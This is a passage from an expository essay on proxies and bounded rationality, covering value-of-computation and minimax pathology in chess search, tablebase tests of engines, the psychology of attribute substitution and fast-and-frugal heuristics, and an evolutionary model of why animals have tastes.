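Every extra second of search leaves less time for later moves. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that a program should continue only while the expected improvement in its choice exceeds the cost of the time. This rule applies to one calculation at a time, whereas bounded optimality applies to a whole program. The net gain is the *value of computation*. If V(a) is the current score of move a, and V′(a) is its score after a further calculation c, then

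value of c = E[max V′(a)] − max V(a) − cost of c.

Suppose move A scores +1.0 and move B scores +0.6. Ten more seconds spent on B have a 20 per cent chance of raising its score to +1.8 and an 80 per cent chance of lowering it to +0.3. If the score rises, the player switches to B and gains 0.8 pawns. Otherwise the player still plays A and gains nothing. The expected improvement is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 pawns, so the player should keep thinking only if ten seconds on the clock are worth less than that.

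In *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, Liu (1999) says computing is pointless when the time it takes is worth more than the gain, or when the result cannot change the decision. If the extra ten seconds could only move B's score to +0.3 or +0.9, they would be useless even with time to spare, because the player would choose A either way. For the same reason, a player with only one legal move should make it immediately.

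A program has to estimate these probabilities, for example from how much scores changed in earlier searches, and the estimate must take little computation. The program also measures the improvement by its own evaluation, so if it misjudges positions, it will misjudge when to stop.

The rule assumes that the program interprets new scores correctly. If it does, further calculation will not, on average, make its choice worse, ignoring the time it takes. But minimax treats the scores at the horizon as exact.

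### When deeper search makes the choice worse

Nau (1980) reported in *Pathology on Game Trees* that for an infinite class of game trees, searching deeper makes the decision more and more random. This was surprising because chess and checkers programs had consistently played better when they searched deeper.

Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, proved a more general version. His theorem makes four assumptions:

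- Every position offers the same number of moves, and that number is large enough.
- No line of play ends before the search reaches its horizon.
- The evaluation contains random error, and every position has at least some minimum chance of getting the highest possible score.
- That chance depends only to a limited extent on the scores of other positions at the same depth.

Under these conditions, the probability that all available moves get the same score approaches 1 as the search gets deeper. When they do, the program has to choose among them at random.

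A simple case shows how this happens. Suppose each position has two moves, and the evaluation gives half the positions at the horizon, picked at random, the highest score for White. One level up, White chooses and needs only one of the two moves to lead to that score, which happens 75 per cent of the time. At the next level Black chooses, and White keeps the highest score only if both moves lead to it, which has a probability of 0.75², or 56 per cent. After ten levels, 98 per cent of positions have the highest score, and the scores no longer distinguish good moves from bad ones. With two moves per position, the share approaches 100 per cent whenever it starts above 38.2 per cent. This threshold falls towards zero as the number of moves per position grows.

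Nau also simulated two artificial games, which he called P-games and N-games. In both, the players take turns dividing a board into equal strips and keeping one of them, until one square remains and decides the winner. In P-games, each square is a win or a loss at random. In N-games, each choice in the tree adds or subtracts a point, and the total decides what the final square is worth. Positions with the same parent therefore tend to have similar strength in N-games but not in P-games. He evaluated positions in both games by the share of remaining squares that were good for the player.

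For games of seven moves with five options at each move, Nau measured how often the program preferred a winning move to a losing one, which would be half the time if it guessed.

| Search depth | P-games | N-games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.594 | 0.969 |
| 2 | 0.566 | 0.992 |
| 3 | 0.559 | 0.992 |
| 4 | 0.555 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.538 | 0.998 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the P-games, each extra level of search made the decision worse until the search came within one move of the end, where it made no mistakes. P-games of the same length with only two options per move showed no such decline. Neither game meets all the conditions of the theorem, so the effect evidently also occurs in games the theorem doesn't cover.

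Nau tried replacing minimax with a procedure that treats the scores as independent probabilities of winning and multiplies them. In P-games with two options per move, its decisions improved as it searched deeper. But when the two procedures played each other, the new one won only slightly more often, taking 54 per cent of the games at depth 6. Nau's explanation was that a player has to make better decisions throughout a game to win it, and the new procedure was much better only at certain points.

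### Why chess mostly escapes

According to Zuckerman et al., programs that searched deeper have almost always played better in popular games such as chess and checkers. Nau attributes this to the similarity between neighbouring positions in chess. A move usually changes the position only a little, so most positions that follow from a strong one are strong too. Their evaluation errors are also likely to be related, because a formula that overrates one position for its extra pawn will overrate the next one for the same reason. Errors do less harm under minimax when they are shared, because they affect competing moves alike.

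Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who invented the P-games, doubted that the resemblance in chess was strong enough, because a player can ruin almost any position with one bad enough move. He attributed the success of minimax to early decisive positions, such as sudden mates and traps. The evaluation is more reliable near these positions, and a deeper search finds more of them. Pearl showed that in one class of games, the evaluation error must fall by more than half with each extra level of search to avoid the pathology, but that the pathology disappears if some lines of play end early at random.

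Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko tested both explanations in *Search Versus Knowledge*, using a real chess ending, king and rook against king. They took a table of the exact number of moves to mate for all 28,056 distinct positions and added random errors to it. In this ending, neighbouring positions are related and there are many opportunities to blunder, yet deeper search did not generally make the scores more accurate.

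The reason was an optimizer's curse inside the search. White wants to mate quickly, so it picks the lowest number at the last level, which is more likely than the others to be too low. As a result, the search underestimated the distance to mate. This bias affected all moves about equally, so it did not change their order much. When the researchers subtracted it, the scores did become more accurate with depth if the original errors had a standard deviation below about three moves. The quality of play also improved until it levelled off. With standard deviations of 5 and 20 moves, White could not force mate within the 50 moves allowed.

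Sadikov and his colleagues concluded that this bias had hidden the benefit of minimax in earlier mathematical studies. That is plausible for studies that measured the accuracy of the scores. It is less convincing for Nau's simulations, which counted correct decisions, because adding the same amount to every score would not change those decisions. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) gives another possible explanation. In its model, scores can take any real value instead of a few fixed ones, and a suitable model of the evaluation error is enough to remove the pathology. Several features of chess may well contribute, and the studies do not show how much each one matters.

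### Checking the proxy against exact results

An *endgame tablebase* lists the exact result of every position with certain pieces. Shannon dismissed such a table for the whole game as impossible, but a tablebase covers only a small part of it. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that programmers usually build tablebases by working backwards from the end of the game. They first mark the checkmate positions, then those from which a player can reach one of them, and so on. When no more positions can be marked as won or lost, the rest are draws.

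With a tablebase, researchers can define an error without relying on anyone's judgement. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) counts a move as an error if, according to the tablebase, it turns the player's win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Even the world's best players make such errors in positions with few pieces.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, applied this test to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess mainly by playing against itself. One output of its neural network suggests moves, and another estimates the value of a position. A search uses both to explore promising lines. The researchers compared an early, weak version of the network with a much stronger one, each with and without a search of 400 simulated lines per move. The following totals cover six four-piece endings, with a little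 over 20.6 million positions.

| | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong network | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

Search removed most of the mistakes in both cases. But the strong network without search still made far fewer mistakes than the weak network with 400 simulations, so in these endings using a better proxy prevented more mistakes than adding search to a poor one.

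More search did not help in every position. In one, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The network first suggested the pawn move, but its value estimate was slightly higher for the king move, 0.146 against 0.105, so searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose the king move. The program returned to the pawn move only from about 2,700 simulations on, when it searched deeply enough to confirm the win. A real chess program thus made a worse decision after more search because its evaluation was wrong, although this is not Nau's pathology, since the program doesn't use minimax.

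The errors are not spread evenly over positions either, as they would be if they were random noise. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested Stockfish 15.1 and Leela without search on positions with three to five pieces. Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47 per cent of won positions and 1.67 per cent of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32 and 1.07 per cent respectively. When White had a queen and a rook against a single pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 87 per cent of the won positions that Stockfish misplayed, but in only 57.5 per cent of those it played correctly.

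### Engines and tablebases in 2026

Up to version 11, Stockfish used a hand-written evaluation based on the position and activity of the pieces, similar to Shannon's formula but much more elaborate. *Chess AI* (2021) describes how version 12 introduced a small neural network, trained to predict the score the old evaluation would give after a moderately deep search. The network is therefore a better proxy that was trained on an earlier one. It takes about twice as long to evaluate a position, but the gain in quality more than makes up for the lost speed. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) compared versions 11 and 12 on a position from a game between Stockfish 8 and AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, and found that their evaluations differed by 0.79 pawns, enough to change the expected result.

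How good an evaluation is depends on the target. *Zugwise* (2026), a paper on reading handwritten chess scoresheets, used Stockfish 19 as the strongest evaluation available and tested whether it could help correct misread moves. Ranking the possible corrections by Stockfish's score alone put the right one first only about half the time. The target was the move the player had written down, and people often write down bad moves.

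Tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces. In February 2026 the chess site Lichess added a partial eight-piece table, which takes up 63 tebibytes, according to Lichess' *Op1*. It covers only positions where a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on at least one file. A complete set would be far larger. *Tablebase suggestion* (syzygy, 2026) quotes the programmer Kirill Kryukov's count of about 87 trillion legal positions for the biggest single eight-piece ending. That is still a negligible fraction of Shannon's 10⁴³.

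Even these tables can solve a slightly different problem from the one a player faces. IRLchess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026) mentions a position in the new table that takes 584 moves to win. In a real game, the opponent could claim a draw long before that, because the rules allow it after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.

The larger tables also show that a program can badly misjudge a position and still choose correctly, since the best move only needs to score higher than the others. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* discusses a position in which Black has only one winning move. A strong engine with six-piece tables found that move within a minute on a laptop, but rated Black as only slightly better.

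This may be why exact tables add so little to a program's playing strength. In the forum discussion *Tablebase suggestion*, Jouni Uski posted the results of 50,000 fast games between Stockfish with six-piece tables and Stockfish without them. The version without the tables won 13,671 games and lost 13,853, a difference within the margin of error. In this test, Stockfish did almost as well with its proxy and a search as with the exact answers, though looking up a table also takes time, and longer games might give a different result.

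## Human judgement by a single cue

People often judge by a stand-in without noticing that they are no longer answering the original question, whereas a chess programmer knows that an evaluation function stands in for a position's true value, because someone had to write or train it. Psychologists disagree about how much harm this unnoticed substitution does. Some have collected the errors it produces, while others have found that one well-chosen piece of information, or *cue*, can predict better than a formula that weighs every available cue.

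### Answering an easier question

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, named the process *attribute substitution*. Someone sets out to assess one attribute of a thing (the target attribute) but assesses a related one that comes to mind more easily (the heuristic attribute). In his Nobel lecture of the same year, Kahneman gave the example of a person asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. The person may answer according to how easily quick break-ups come to mind.

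Judging by a single cue is proxy substitution within one judgement, and it often works. People judge how far away a mountain is partly by how blurred it looks, and distant mountains usually look more blurred. But relying on blur also makes people overestimate distances in fog and underestimate them on clear days.

A hiring committee that counts papers knows it is doing so, and can ask how well the count tracks good research. People who have substituted one attribute for another usually don't realise it, so they don't know there is anything to check. According to Kahneman, they correct or abandon the judgement when they do notice the substitution, but slow, deliberate thinking tends not to detect it.

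### The Tom W. study

An experimenter can tell whether people are answering the easy question or the hard one only if the two have different answers. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1972) described a fictitious graduate student called Tom W., who is intelligent but not very creative, likes order, writes dull prose with the occasional corny pun, and has little sympathy for other people.

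They gave the sketch to 114 graduate students in psychology, who ranked nine fields by how likely Tom was to be studying each. These students also learned that a psychologist had written the sketch from projective tests, such as inkblots, while Tom was still at school. Another 69 people ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. A third group, of 65, never saw the sketch and estimated the share of all first-year graduate students in each field. The results for five fields follow, with 1 as the highest rank.

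| Field | Mean rank for likelihood | Mean rank for similarity | Estimated share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 2.5 | 2.1 | 7% |
| Engineering | 2.6 | 2.9 | 9% |
| Business administration | 4.3 | 3.9 | 15% |
| Humanities and education | 7.6 | 7.2 | 20% |
| Social science and social work | 8.0 | 8.2 | 17% |

Across all nine fields, judged likelihood correlated .97 with similarity and −.65 with the estimated share of students. Similarity is evidence and should have had some influence, but by these estimates students of humanities and education outnumbered computer scientists by about three to one. Computer science is therefore the better guess only if a sketch like Tom's is more than about three times as common among computer scientists as among the larger group. More than 95 per cent of the psychology students ranked computer science as more likely, although their median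 estimate was that predictions of a student's field from projective tests are correct only 23 per cent of the time.

In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told people the base rates. They told 85 people that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told 86 others that it described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch describes an engineer should be (70/30)² ≈ 5.4 times higher in the second group. If the first group gave a sketch a 50 per cent chance of describing an engineer, the second should therefore have given it 84 per cent. The groups' averages were 50 and 55 per cent. When people had no sketch, they used the base rates correctly and answered 30 and 70 per cent. But when they read about a man called Dick, whose description contained nothing relevant to his profession, both groups ignored the base rates and answered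 50 per cent.

Kahneman finds it implausible that educated respondents simply understood "likely" to mean "similar". The best-known problem of this type concerns Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. In the original study, 89 per cent of people ranked it as more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A preregistered replication with 1,032 participants found the same effect and no sign that ambiguous wording caused it. Chan and Feldman have planned a replication of the Tom W. study and its companions with about 800 participants. Rahal (2024), in *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*, accepted the plan before they collected any data.

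These studies are good evidence of which cue people use, but they can't show how often it misleads them, because Kahneman and Tversky deliberately made Tom resemble students in the less popular fields. In everyday life, the group a person most resembles may well be a common one more often than it was here.

### Dating and happiness

Life satisfaction is even harder to judge, since nobody can review a whole life while filling in a questionnaire. Schwarz and Strack (1999) argue in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being* that people stop searching their memories once they have enough to answer with, which is a form of satisficing, and that a recent question can supply the material. Strack, Martin and Schwarz had asked students how happy they were with their lives and how often they went on dates. The answers correlated at −.12 when the happiness question came first and at .66 when the dating question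 did. Kahneman interprets this as attribute substitution, in which the dating question evokes a feeling about one's love life that is still present when one answers the happiness question.

In a similar study of marriage, the correlation between marital satisfaction and life satisfaction depended on the surrounding questions. It was .32 when the general question came first and .67 when the marriage question did. The latter figure fell to .46 when people had also just answered questions about work and leisure, and to .18 when an introduction announced that two questions about well-being would follow. Schwarz and Strack explain that nobody in a conversation wants to hear the same thing twice, so people took the general question to be about the rest of their lives. Asking explicitly about life "aside from your marriage" gave nearly the same result, .20. People can therefore leave out a readily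 available cue when they have a reason to.

The size of these effects is doubtful. According to Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, only a few studies by Schwarz and Strack themselves found such large ones. Other researchers have found much weaker effects, often too small to distinguish from chance, and the blog cites a 2005 meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi. Question order does sometimes matter. In *Life Satisfaction Judgments and Item-Order Effects Across Cultures*, Saeki, Oishi and colleagues found that Americans gave more weight than Japanese people to the best parts of their lives, especially just after answering questions about them. But a correlation of .66 is probably not typical, and the Tom W. and engineer studies are better evidence for substitution.

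### Take-the-best

Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021) trace part of psychologists' low opinion of human judgement to a change of method in the 1970s, when experimenters began mostly describing problems in words instead of letting people learn from experience. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues instead took real questions with known answers and measured how often a simple rule got them right.

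Their standard example is deciding which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed a rule called *take-the-best*:

1. If you recognize only one of the cities, choose that one.
2. If you recognize both, check the most valid cue for each city.
3. If one city has the feature and the other lacks it, choose the city that has it and stop.
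4. Otherwise go on to the next most valid cue.
5. If no cue separates the cities, guess.

A cue's validity is the share of correct choices it gives among the pairs it separates, or R/(R + W) for R right and W wrong answers. Gigerenzer and Goldstein used nine cues for the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Being the national capital had a validity of 1.00, hosting a major trade fair .91, and having a football team in the top league .87. The least valid cue, whether a city was in the former East Germany, scored .51, barely better than chance. A very valid cue may seldom apply. The 83 cities make 3,403 pairs, and the capital cue separates only the 82 that include Berlin.

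Neither Munich nor Heidelberg is the capital, but only Munich hosts major trade fairs, so the rule correctly picks Munich as the larger city without considering Heidelberg's famous university. The rule gets Leverkusen and Bonn wrong. The first two cues don't separate them, so it picks Leverkusen for its football team, although Bonn has about twice as many people.

Under take-the-best, once a cue settles a choice, no later cue can overturn it. For yes-or-no cues, this is the same as adding points with weights of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, because each weight is larger than all the later ones combined. Take-the-best should therefore do well where the first few cues are much more informative than the rest, and badly where many cues matter about equally.

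### Fitted data and new data

In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's simulations of people with varying knowledge of the cities, take-the-best and multiple regression both got about two thirds of the comparisons right. The tie was surprising because regression used all the cues and is the standard statistical method for finding the best weights.

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999), in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, extended the comparison to 20 data sets, on subjects ranging from house prices to school dropout rates. They fitted each method to half of the cases in each data set and tested it on the other half, repeating this with many random splits. They also tested two more rules. One counted the cues in favour of each option, weighting them equally. The other, called minimalist, worked like take-the-best but checked the cues in random order.

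| Method | Cues checked on average | Correct on fitted data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the old cases best, but its score fell nine points on new ones, while take-the-best's fell four. The order of the cues matters, since minimalist used almost as many cues as take-the-best and scored six points lower.

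A lead of three points over regression is modest, and the setting favoured simple rules. The researchers had reduced numerical cues to yes or no, which discarded detail that regression could have used, and many of the data sets were small. There are also stronger methods than regression. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, Frugal, and Rational*, compared take-the-best with neural networks, decision trees and a method based on stored examples, using the German cities data. Take-the-best did well, but not noticeably better than the others.

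People do not always follow the take-the-best rule. In *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?* (Newell and Shanks, 2003), participants had to buy each cue, and many kept buying after they had found one that separated the options. They bought fewer cues when each one cost more. The evidence that take-the-best works is therefore stronger than the evidence that most people think this way.

### Why ignoring information can help

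Statisticians divide a method's expected squared error on new cases into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the truth and the method's average prediction over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

Suppose a department wants to predict the quality of applicants' later research from eight facts about them, and has records of n earlier hires. The facts are unrelated to each other and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One is a strong cue, and the other seven each have a true weight of only 0.15. The noise has a variance of 1.

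If the department fits a regression to all eight facts, it has no bias, but errors in the eight weights it estimates from n records add 8/(n − 9) to its expected error. If it uses only the strong cue, it ignores seven real influences, which adds a squared bias of 7 × 0.15² ≈ 0.16, plus a little for the one weight it estimates. With 20 records, the full regression adds 0.73 to the noise and the single cue adds 0.22. With 100 records, the full regression adds 0.09 and the single cue 0.17. The full regression becomes more accurate than the single cue at about 54 records.

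The seven weaker facts contain useful information however many records the department has, but with few records it cannot tell how to weight them, and a badly estimated weight does more harm than no weight. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, found a similar pattern in take-the-best itself. They built a version that allowed for overlap between the cues when ordering them. It fitted the German cities better than the original but generally predicted new ones less well, because its ordering depended more on which cities were in the sample.

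### Equal weights

A method can also avoid estimating weights by making them all equal. Robyn Dawes, an American psychologist, showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that equal weights can predict better than regression or human judges. To predict the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois, he standardized the available measures and added them up. The sum had a correlation of .60 with the actual grades, compared with .57 for regression weights tested on new students and .33 for human judges. For professors' later ratings of graduate students at the University of Oregon, the correlations were .48 for equal weights, .38 for regression and .19 for the admissions committee.

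In another of his examples, distinguishing neurotic from psychotic patients by a personality test, regression did clearly better than equal weights, with a correlation of .46 against .34. The study had 861 patients, enough to estimate the weights fairly accurately, so this is the result one would expect from the division into bias and variance.

Equal weights usually lose little accuracy because different weightings of the same cues tend to give similar totals. For the department that values research, x, three times as much as teaching, y, the plain sum x + y has a correlation of 0.89 with the target 3x + y if the two abilities are unrelated and vary equally. This rises to 0.96 if the abilities have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and drops to 0.76 if they have a correlation of −0.5. A negative correlation can easily arise on a shortlist, where everyone has a high total and those who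 are stronger in research tend to be weaker in teaching. A department could sensibly use the plain sum to draw up its shortlist and think harder about the weights when it makes the final choice.

### Which shortcut is worth its error

Take-the-best sometimes loses accuracy and saves effort. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what accuracy and effort are worth. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, make the comparison explicit. Let H be the set of procedures that a mind can carry out. The best one for a given environment is

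h* = argmax (expected utility of the result of h − expected cost of computing it), over all h in H.

This method is close to bounded optimality, but it includes a separate penalty for mental effort and applies to parts of human thinking instead of whole programs. A researcher first specifies the problem that a mental ability solves, then assumes a set of procedures and the effort each one takes, and works out which is best. If people behave differently, the researcher revises the assumptions.

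The fitted results above allow a rough estimate of when extra cues are worth looking up. Suppose someone already knows the right weights, so that regression gets 77 per cent of answers right and take-the-best gets 75. Regression uses 5.3 more cues to gain those two percentage points. If a correct answer is worth £100, the extra accuracy is worth £2 per question, so looking up the additional cues is worthwhile only if each costs less than about 38 pence. On new data there is no trade-off, because take-the-best uses fewer cues and is also more accurate.

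Working out h* is itself hard, so the regress about deciding how to decide could arise here too. In an earlier paper, *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017), Lieder and Griffiths suggested that people avoid it by gradually learning how accurate and how slow each strategy is on each kind of problem, and choosing accordingly. Their model accounted for how people's choice of strategy changed with practice in tasks from decision making to arithmetic.

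A researcher could make almost any mistake look rational by assuming that avoiding it would have taken too much effort. In the engineer study, however, participants had the base rate in front of them and used it correctly when they had no sketch, so taking it into account would have required very little extra effort. Their error is therefore hard to explain as a way to save effort on that task. Judging by resemblance might still be an efficient habit over a lifetime, but to show this, researchers would have to measure how often resemblance and frequency disagree outside the laboratory.

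### Caring about the proxy itself

So far, the cue has mattered only as a guide to something else. Andreou (2024), in *Preferences, Proxies, and Rationality*, asks what follows if an agent cares about the proxy. She is interested in subjective responses, such as how tasty a food seems or how comfortable a chair feels. Taste, for example, can serve as a rough guide to what is nourishing. Her argument concerns ideal *instrumental rationality*, which means pursuing one's ends well, whatever they are:

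1. Proxies can be messy even when they are easy to recognize, and may then prompt incomplete or cyclic preferences.
2. An ideally rational agent may care about a proxy instead of the thing it is a proxy for.
3. Therefore incomplete and cyclic preferences are not always irrational.

Preferences are incomplete if an agent neither prefers one of two options nor finds them equally good. Someone may have no preference between a coffee and a tea, and still have none when the coffee gets slightly better. If they had found the two equally good, they would prefer the improved coffee.

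The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man whose preferences are cyclic, meaning that they lead back to where they started. The man wears a device that delivers an electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. He gets $10,000 each time he turns it up by one, and he can never turn it down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. But setting 1,000 is agony, and he would give back all the money to return to zero.

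Most decision theorists regard cyclic preferences as irrational, so the argument depends largely on the second premise. That premise seems false of an agent who still wants nourishment and has unlimited means of evaluation, because such an agent could assess nourishment directly, and going by taste would only introduce errors. The premise is much more plausible for an agent who just wants tasty food. On the usual view, instrumental rationality doesn't tell people what to want, and wanting food to taste good is ordinary. But then taste is this agent's target, and it is a proxy only for people who want something else.

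The argument can still work under that change of label, because it needs only some permissible concern that produces messy responses. A defender of the standard view could reply that agents may care about taste but should not leave the resulting preferences in a cycle, just as people may believe what they see but should address the conflict when two glimpses disagree. On this view, the agent should remove the cycle, for instance by averaging many tastings into a score. Andreou's position is stronger if the agent cares about how each food tastes next to the alternative, because the score would then be another proxy.

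The traditional case against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay £1 for any swap it prefers. Starting with A, it pays to get C, then B, then A again, and has lost £3. Andreou replies that this shows only that a rational agent would not naively follow such preferences. She points out that orderly preferences can cause trouble too. If a wine keeps improving for ever, someone who always prefers to wait will never drink it, so a sensible owner has to open the bottle at some point despite preferring a later date. The comparison works, but if preferences don't settle when to stop, the agent needs a plan or some other standard that does. Her conclusion is easier to accept for incomplete preferences than for cyclic ones, since an agent with no preference between coffee and tea can usually take either.

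### Steady errors and decaying proxies

None of the examples in this section so far resembles the department whose publication count rises while its research gets worse. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues that proxies tend to fail when agents are rewarded by them. According to one of the commentaries published with it, heuristics fail too, but they do not usually get worse through use. People who judge how common an event is by how easily examples come to mind will go wrong when the news covers a rare event heavily, and they will make the same kind of mistake next year. The mistake need not get worse, because their memory is not rewarded for misleading them. The commentary adds that a heuristic that did get worse with use would probably have disappeared, so the ones still in common use are a favourable selection.

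One rule for treating heart attack patients asks at most three yes-or-no questions, about heart rate, age and blood pressure. The rule can be wrong about a patient whose blood pressure is high for an unusual reason. But doctors whose hospital requires them to use it have little reason to distort the answers, because they and the hospital both want the patients to live.

The difference therefore depends more on whether anyone gains by influencing the cue than on whether psychologists call something a heuristic. Strangers may overestimate Leverkusen's population because they have heard of its football team, but the city did not acquire the team for that purpose. A restaurant, however, gains when passers-by judge it by the queue outside, and it can lengthen the queue by seating people slowly.

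## Evolved preferences: why animals want things other than offspring

People who enjoy sweet food usually want the taste itself and aren't using it to estimate anything. Yet the liking for sugar presumably spread because it helped their ancestors survive and have children. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why selection didn't produce creatures that want only successful descendants. They show that this single desire would work best for creatures that fully understood how the world works, but that creatures with an imperfect understanding do better if they also like certain acts for their own sake.

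The number of surviving offspring determines which traits spread, so it functions like a target, although selection has no aims. A taste for food is a proxy for that target, but the animal wants good food for its own sake.

### A model of eating

In the model, an animal can accept or reject an option, such as food that is risky to get. It survives long enough to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. The true advantage of accepting is Δ = p − q, and the animal should accept whenever Δ is positive.

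The animal doesn't know either probability. It receives a noisy signal of each, s_p and s_q, and converts these into estimates with a rule φ, so its estimated advantage is δ = φ(s_p) − φ(s_q). It has to use the same rule for both signals, even if one is much more reliable.

The animal gets a utility of 1 if it survives to reproduce and 0 if it doesn't, and accepting food gives it an additional utility y. It therefore accepts when y + δ > 0, where δ is the change it believes eating makes to its probability of surviving to reproduce. If y = 0, it eats only because it believes that eating will help it survive. If y is positive, it enjoys eating and will eat even when it thinks that doing so slightly reduces its chances.

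Samuelson and Swinkels look for the y that gives the highest chance of success, since animals with that y would come to dominate the population. A small increase in y matters only to an animal that was almost indifferent, with δ close to −y. If accepting is better on average in those cases, a higher y improves the animal's chances, and if it is worse, a lower y does. So the best y satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0.

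This assumes that a higher estimate never goes with a lower true advantage on average. For y = 0 to be best, two options that seem equally good to the animal must be equally good on average. An animal that processes its signals flawlessly meets this condition. It still makes mistakes because the signals are noisy, but no taste could reduce those mistakes. An animal that misreads its signals could meet the condition only if its errors happened to cancel at exactly that point. This is why Samuelson and Swinkels say that y = 0 is optimal if, and "generically only if", the animal processes its signals flawlessly.

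A taste for an act makes up for an animal's errors in judging that act, and need not reflect how valuable the act is. An animal that likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it doesn't also need to enjoy courtship.

### How strong a taste should be

As an illustration, suppose that eating improves the animal's chance of success by m on average, and that the true advantage varies from one occasion to the next with variance s. The animal's estimate is the true advantage plus independent noise with variance t, and the animal takes it at face value. If both the advantage and the noise follow normal distributions,

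E[Δ | δ = d] = (t·m + s·d) / (s + t).

Setting d = −y and the whole expression equal to zero gives

y = m · t/s.

The taste should be strong if food usually benefits the animal a lot, if the benefit varies little, and if the animal's information is poor. As the information improves, t approaches zero and so does y.

The animal's estimates of how much eating helps are noisy, but the errors average zero. It still needs a taste for food because food usually helps, so an estimate that eating makes no difference is probably too low. A statistician would shrink the estimate towards the average benefit, which is also the remedy for the optimizer's curse. The animal doesn't know the average or the variances, but its taste for food leads it to the same decisions.

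Suppose eating raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The gains below are in percentage points, compared with never eating.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Best y | Gain with y = 0 | Gain with the best y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 11.7 | 12.0 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 9.4 | 10.6 |

An animal that ate everything would gain 10 points. When information is noisiest, an animal without the taste gains less than that, so it would do better to ignore its estimates and eat everything. An animal with the taste gains slightly more than 10 points, because it still refuses food that seems very dangerous.

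When information is almost useless, the best y is so large that it almost completely determines the action. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an example. People can hold off a blink for only a few seconds, perhaps because they seldom have reliable information that blinking would be a bad idea.

### Why selection doesn't install better beliefs

Selection cannot make tastes unnecessary by improving the rule φ, because no single rule can suit signals of different quality. In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the animal observes it exactly. The other probability, q, is always 1/3, but the animal's signal about it is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The animal should accept whenever p is above 1/3. Without a taste, an animal that applies the same increasing rule to both signals accepts whenever the first is higher than the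 second, whatever the rule is, and succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If the rule takes the signals at face value, the best taste, y = 1/3, raises the success rate to 52.5 per cent. An animal that knew q would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time.

Separate rules for each kind of signal would solve this, but they would be very hard for selection to produce. Selection can increase a species' taste for carrots by favouring individuals who happen to like them slightly more, without any of them knowing about vitamin A. Building in knowledge of what vitamin A does for the body, and how that affects reproduction, would require trial and error over vastly more possibilities. Humans do seem to be born with some knowledge of grammar, but basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of what people now know about nutrition would take thousands.

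Individuals can't learn all this in a lifetime either. By the time someone found out by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births, it would be too late to use the knowledge, and people can't learn much about the risk of famine next year from many years of plenty. A bigger brain would help, but brains use a lot of energy, and large heads make childbirth more dangerous.

The general result requires only that beliefs be cruder than the situations animals face, and these arguments make that plausible. Samuelson and Swinkels acknowledge that limiting the animal to a single rule is a simplification.

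### One taste for several situations

Tastes are also too crude to fit every situation. Eating a steak gives much the same pleasure whether it was within reach or had to be hunted for. In another of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, accepting succeeds 56 per cent of the time on average in each of two situations, and rejecting succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The chance that accepting succeeds ranges from 1/8 to 1 in the first situation, which could be the hunt, but only from 3/8 to 3/4 in the second, which could be the steak within reach. The agent knows the chance of success from accepting exactly but has only a noisy signal of the chance from rejecting.

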